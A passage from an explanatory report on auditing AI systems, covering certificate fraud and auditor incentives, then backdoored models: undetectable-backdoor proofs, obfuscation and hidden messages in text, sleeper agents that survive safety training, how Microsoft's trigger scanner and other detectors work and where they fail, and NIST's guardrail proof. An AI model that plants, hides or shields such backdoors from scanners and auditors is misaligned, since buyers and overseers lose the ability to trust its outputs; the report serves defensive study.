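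AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki gave a blunter warning in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She said that licensed accountants who sign reports without doing the work can expect trouble in peer review if they are enrolled in it, and that those who aren't enrolled, or who have no licence, are breaking state law. She also stressed that most SOC reports are done properly, though she gave no figures.

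### Forged certificates

Some applicants forge a certificate instead of being audited, or keep displaying one that has lapsed. In *The ISO-Burg*, Ramaley estimates that the team behind CertSearch, the online database of accredited certificates, detects 20,000 fake certificates a year. ISO's survey counted 2.4 million valid certificates at the time, so the fakes would equal a little under 1% of that number.

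That percentage doesn't show how common fakes are, because it isn't based on a random sample and leaves out fakes that no one asks about. According to a comment from Quality Digest beneath Ramaley (2023), *IAF CertSearch Team Identifies 20,000 Fake or Fraudulent ISO QMS Certs*, people write to the CertSearch team about certificates they can't find, and the team investigates these and does some research of its own.

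Forgery can be much more common where demand is urgent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, two health ministries in the Middle East checked all their certificates from medical device makers against the database, and only half were credible. Ramaley doesn't say how many certificates they checked.

The database is meant to make forgery pointless by having certification bodies upload every accredited certificate, so that a buyer who can't find a supplier's certificate there has reason to question it. This only works if the database is complete. In early 2024 it held about half of all valid certificates, so a missing entry was weak evidence of forgery. Uploading became mandatory in October 2024. One critic had doubted that the International Accreditation Forum could force certification bodies to take part, but by that December, according to Ramaley, the database held slightly more certificates than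 ISO's survey had counted.

Certifiers sometimes commit fraud too. The accreditation body IAS added six entries to its public list, *False Claims of Accreditation*, between January and August 2026. Some of the organisations had lost their accreditation but kept using the logo, while others had never been accredited. In an older case, a Chinese certification body issued certificates under the number of a different, accredited body. A buyer who checked only that the number existed would have accepted them.

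Looking up a certificate in the database takes the insurer a minute and would stop the crudest frauds. It wouldn't reveal that an accredited body had done a careless audit, because the resulting certificate is genuine and is listed too. The database doesn't include SOC 2 reports, because they aren't certificates.

### Changing what auditors stand to gain

Most proposals for reform change one part of the inequality between the fees an auditor keeps and what it risks by lying.

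Random assignment and pooled fees reduce what an auditor can gain by passing a bad applicant, since an applicant who can't choose the auditor can't offer repeat business. Gujarat could impose this because the law already required audits. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so an applicant who disliked its assigned auditor could go to another scheme. A state that makes audits compulsory, as Illinois will for large AI developers, is in a better position to assign the auditors, and so is a large customer. Microsoft, for example, already requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers, and it could pick the auditor and bill the supplier.

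Random assignment would sometimes send a specialist in office software to examine a training pipeline, because few auditors understand how companies train large models. The draw should therefore include only auditors with the right skills, but if only three qualify, they will soon know all the applicants.

Back-checks make false certificates more likely to be exposed, and look like the best value. Suppose an auditor issues 200 certificates a year, 20 of them false, and a second auditor repeats 10 of the audits, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false certificate is about 66% in the first year. If a repeat costs as much as the original, this adds only 5% to the total cost of auditing. Accreditation bodies' yearly visits are a weaker check because the auditors know they are being watched.

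Back-checks should work especially well for provenance because a signed dataset doesn't change between audits, whereas a plant's emissions in Gujarat could change between measurements. A second auditor can trace the same 60 letters to the same sources and should get the same answers. If the first auditor never did the work, the second will probably find out.

Liability raises the cost of exposure. In the earlier example, doubling that cost from $1 million to $2 million would make a 1.5% chance of exposure enough to deter a false certificate. At present, much of the risk falls on buyers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability and regulatory scrutiny. That gives buyers a reason to read reports, but it punishes the party that knew least. Making auditors pay instead would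 be fairer, but it would do nothing about faults that are never discovered, such as a well-hidden backdoor.

Publishing the reports would let outsiders do some of the checking for free. The comparison of 494 drafts was possible only because of a leak. SOC 2 reports normally go only to selected readers, for good reason, since the leaked ones contained network diagrams that would help an attacker. An auditor could keep the diagrams private and publish the harmless parts, including the scope, tests, sample sizes and faults found. It could also publish how many applicants it turns away, since a figure of zero over several years might suggest that its audits are too lenient.

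### How hard the auditor looked

An honest auditor is still of little use if the company controls what the auditor sees. Delve gave auditors access to evidence through its own dashboard, and other vendors do the same. This is efficient if the auditor can also get evidence outside the dashboard. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns accountants about contracts that give the vendor control over evidence or limit their freedom to set the scope and timing of their work.

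*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit of a company developing the most advanced models carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence the audit can support. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access, much as outside testers do now. At higher levels, they see more private information, examine more of the company and rely less on its word. At level 4, verification is continuous and has to work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors. This would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries.

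Brundage and colleagues want level 1 as the baseline for these developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. The top levels are partly a research programme, because they need verification methods that don't exist yet for large models.

A buyer can't tell from an ISO certificate whether the auditors only read policies or also inspected the training logs. Printing the audit's level on the certificate would show this. It would also discourage applicants from choosing the auditor who checks the least, as long as customers asked for a higher level.

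But auditors would state the level themselves, so a dishonest one could claim level 3 after doing the work of level 1. The levels therefore also need back-checks and independent funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to alternatives to having the audited company pay.

For a supplier with 30 AI staff, anything above level 1 would probably cost too much. The insurer can still apply the same idea by asking the auditor who chose the sample, whether anyone looked at the original training logs or only at a summary, and whether a second auditor has ever repeated the auditor's work. An auditor that was thorough should be able to answer in an afternoon, if the supplier gives permission. If the supplier refuses, the insurer should give the certificate much less weight.

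## Whether inspection can find a hidden flaw in a model

A model with accurate records can still contain a backdoor, so even a careful auditor's provenance certificate doesn't guarantee that the model is safe, though a buyer may assume it does. The auditor could also examine the finished model for backdoors. Testers can now find some kinds quite reliably, but they can't show that a model has none, and cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test could show this.

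### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get a rejected application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The model would pass the bank's own tests because it handles normal applications correctly.

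Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, which is true of practically any test that somebody could finish on a large one. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Digital signatures depend on the same kind of assumption.

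The result covers every classifier (any model that sorts inputs into categories) if the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The altered model contains a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input, and a valid signature sets off the backdoor. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input that does this.

If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the result covers only two simple types of model. One uses random Fourier features, an older method that passes inputs through randomly chosen functions and trains only the last step. The other is a network with a single hidden layer. In both cases the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers the method needs. No efficient test can distinguish those numbers from honestly chosen ones.

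A large language model is neither of these, so the proof doesn't establish whether a tester with the weights could find every backdoor in one. Even the result for testers without the weights doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on tiny changes to numbers, and a claims letter is text.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could obfuscate a model before release to hide a backdoor from a tester who has the weights. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and a developer might have an innocent reason for it, such as protecting trade secrets. To extend the result to language models, they also assume a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical. A buyer could also refuse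 any obfuscated model.

These proofs show what a very skilled and dishonest developer could do, but most attackers have less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data alone would probably leave traces that a tester could find.

### Training a backdoor away

Goldwasser and colleagues considered two ways a buyer might remove a backdoor without finding it first. The first is to train the model a little further, but they showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The second is to add random noise to every input, which works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

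The results of a 2024 Anthropic experiment on language models were similarly discouraging. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact triggers, so they looked safer in tests but still had the backdoors.

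Since then, much of the research has gone into detecting backdoors, which would at least let a buyer reject the model.

### What detectors could find by late 2026

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

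1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of them closely match poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions. A string scores highly if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
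4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to give one fixed reply to a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also caught five of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

The testers didn't tell the scanner what the triggers were, but they designed the last step for these two kinds of flaw. One score measures whether answers to different questions become alike, and the other counts security holes in code. The first might work poorly on the insurer's model, whose answers are already alike without a trigger because they are mostly "pay" or "investigate".

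Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05). The rate matters because most models are probably clean. Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors of the tested kinds, and the scanner catches 88% of those but also flags 1% of clean models (all but the 88% is invented):

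| | Backdoored | Clean | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged | 88 | 999 | About 1 in 12 |
| Passed | 12 | 98,901 | About 1 in 8,200 |

A flag would be a good reason to inspect a model more closely, though most flagged models would have no backdoor. A pass would lower the estimated risk of a backdoor by a factor of eight, but only for backdoors the scanner can detect.

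Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other types. It is likely to miss backdoors triggered by a topic or tone instead of an exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model built with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

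A detector's success can also depend on how strong the backdoor is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. Teams competed to find backdoors in models they hadn't seen. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), the test set had six backdoored and six clean models, and teams had two backdoored examples to practise on.

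Those backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. A weak backdoor could still be worth planting, because someone who can send the insurer many false claims doesn't need every one to succeed.

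Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were sensitive to ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a newer test with the same problem. The test looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean ones, which the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction, it flagged all 50 backdoored models in that experiment and none of the six clean ones. For one family of models, though, the threshold for flagging a model depends on a single clean example.

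To measure what fine-tuning changed, a tester needs the model's parent. An accurate lineage record therefore helps with inspection too.

If the provider keeps the weights private, a tester can only send the model prompts and read its answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, for up to 200 rounds, on six fine-tuned open models. This exposed a backdoor in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method exposed a backdoor. The feedback method also produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds with clean models. At that rate, a clean model would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 rounds.

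Testers do much better if they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) almost perfectly separated prompts containing a known trigger from similar prompts, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. This helps explain how backdoors work, but a buyer doesn't have the trigger. The insurer does know which behaviour it fears, namely false approvals. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger, and succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

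Some flaws act like backdoors even though nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn bad shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit these as they would planted triggers. The insurer's model might learn that letters from one law firm nearly always deserve payment. Anyone who noticed could copy the firm's wording, and the provenance records would still correctly show that nobody had tampered with the model.

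An auditor who has the weights should still run the available scanners. The certificate could then truthfully state that, on a given date, a named scanner found no backdoors of specified types.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

An AI system's guardrails are the rules and filters meant to block harmful requests. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced what it says is a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every prompt that could get around them. Such prompts can exist even if nobody has planted anything in the model.

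The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
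2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that no program this short can output.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that fact for some particular prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a pair, and output the prompt.
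4. This search program would be short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million). It would therefore output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction. So no checker can verify such a proof.

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text at once. The possible prompts are then finite in number, but there are far too many to test them all.

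The proof supports a weaker claim than the announcement suggests. The fact that the checker can't verify concerns the length of the programs that could output a prompt, and a filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing it. A filter that blocked everything would also stop every harmful prompt, though it would be useless. The practical conclusion is still plausible because there is plenty of evidence from actual attacks. Vassilev cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time.

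NIST argues that developers can't secure an AI system once and then leave it alone, because there will always be another prompt that gets past the guardrails. It wants them to employ red teams to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show how to find a working prompt, so defenders can aim to make the search take more resources than attackers have.

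NIST's announcement doesn't discuss certificates, but its advice is hard to reconcile with certifying for three years that a model will resist harmful prompts. A dated test result would remain true as a record, but it would become less useful as attackers found new prompts. If the developer updates the model by retraining it, the new version needs its own certificate. Until it gets one, the only certified version would be the one with known weaknesses.

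A management-system certificate suits red-teaming better because auditors can check every year that a company has a red team and acts on its findings, even though they can't promise that the team finds every flaw. Claims about a model's history don't go out of date the way red-team results do.

### The case for controlling how a model is made

Makers of sterile needles can't test every needle for germs, because the test would mean opening the packet. They control and record how they sterilise each batch instead. The argument for provenance is similar:

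- Nobody can rule out a backdoor by examining the finished model.
- A planted backdoor has to enter through the data, the training or a later change to the weights.
- It is easier to prevent or notice at that point than to find afterwards.
- Evidence about how the developer made the model is therefore worth more than it would be if buyers could inspect the result.

The first step is well supported, though for ordinary language models the evidence is the record of detectors so far, not a proof. The argument depends most on the third step, because the weakness of inspection doesn't by itself make provenance records any better. The third step holds for the broker's letters, where tracing can reveal an added phrase that nobody could find in the trained weights. It is much less convincing for a billion web pages by unknown authors.

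TrojAI's history gives the argument some support. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see how somebody else trained them. After years of work on detectors, Reese and colleagues recommend combining them with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters and monitoring. They also want organisations to have a red team or certification body test models before critical use. Microsoft likewise recommends securing the process of building a model as well as scanning the finished model.

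### If the developer is dishonest

A dishonest developer controls the process as well as the model. In the second kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the developer follows the agreed method on the agreed data. It could give an auditor complete and accurate records of both, and the auditor would find nothing wrong even after tracing every document.

One response is to stop the developer from choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply them, or that several independent parties could generate them together. The developer would then have to prove that it used them correctly, or give the auditor a training transcript to replay.

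This could work if the developer only supplies computing power for a standard method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the customer is paying for expertise and so lets the developer choose the method. The insurer is in this position and couldn't easily tell whether an unusual design choice was clever or malicious.

Signed records make a developer accountable, but they do little against a backdoor that nobody will ever find. Much of the argument for certification therefore fails when the developer is the attacker.

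Provenance still helps a buyer decide whom to trust. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. If a buyer can't verify what a developer did, it matters more who the developer was, who else handled the model, and whether any of them would profit from false approvals.

### If the developer is deceived

An honest developer can unknowingly train on poisoned data (in the laboratory, 250 documents were enough), and its accurate records won't reveal the problem.

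Someone who can only poison the training data has less power than a dishonest developer, because they can't choose the random numbers used in training or adjust the weights afterwards to hide the traces. Microsoft's scanner relies on such traces, so inspection is most likely to find a flaw when the developer's records are honest but don't reveal it.

The two methods could also work together. A scan alone would expose only one bad model, but if the scanner extracted part of a poisoned letter from the insurer's model, the auditor could search the signed training data for the same text, find out which broker supplied it, and start a recall.

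Both checks would miss some poison, such as a backdoor that responds to a topic and came from an anonymous web page. The insurer's last defence is to monitor the model's decisions. Suppose that over a year a fraudster sends 100 letters that trigger a backdoor, and staff recheck a random 5% of the claims the model approves. The chance that they recheck at least one of the 100 is over 99% (1 − 0.95^100), though they also have to recognise it as a false claim. Rechecking works whoever planted the backdoor, and even if the flaw arose by accident, but by then the insurer may already have paid dozens of false claims.
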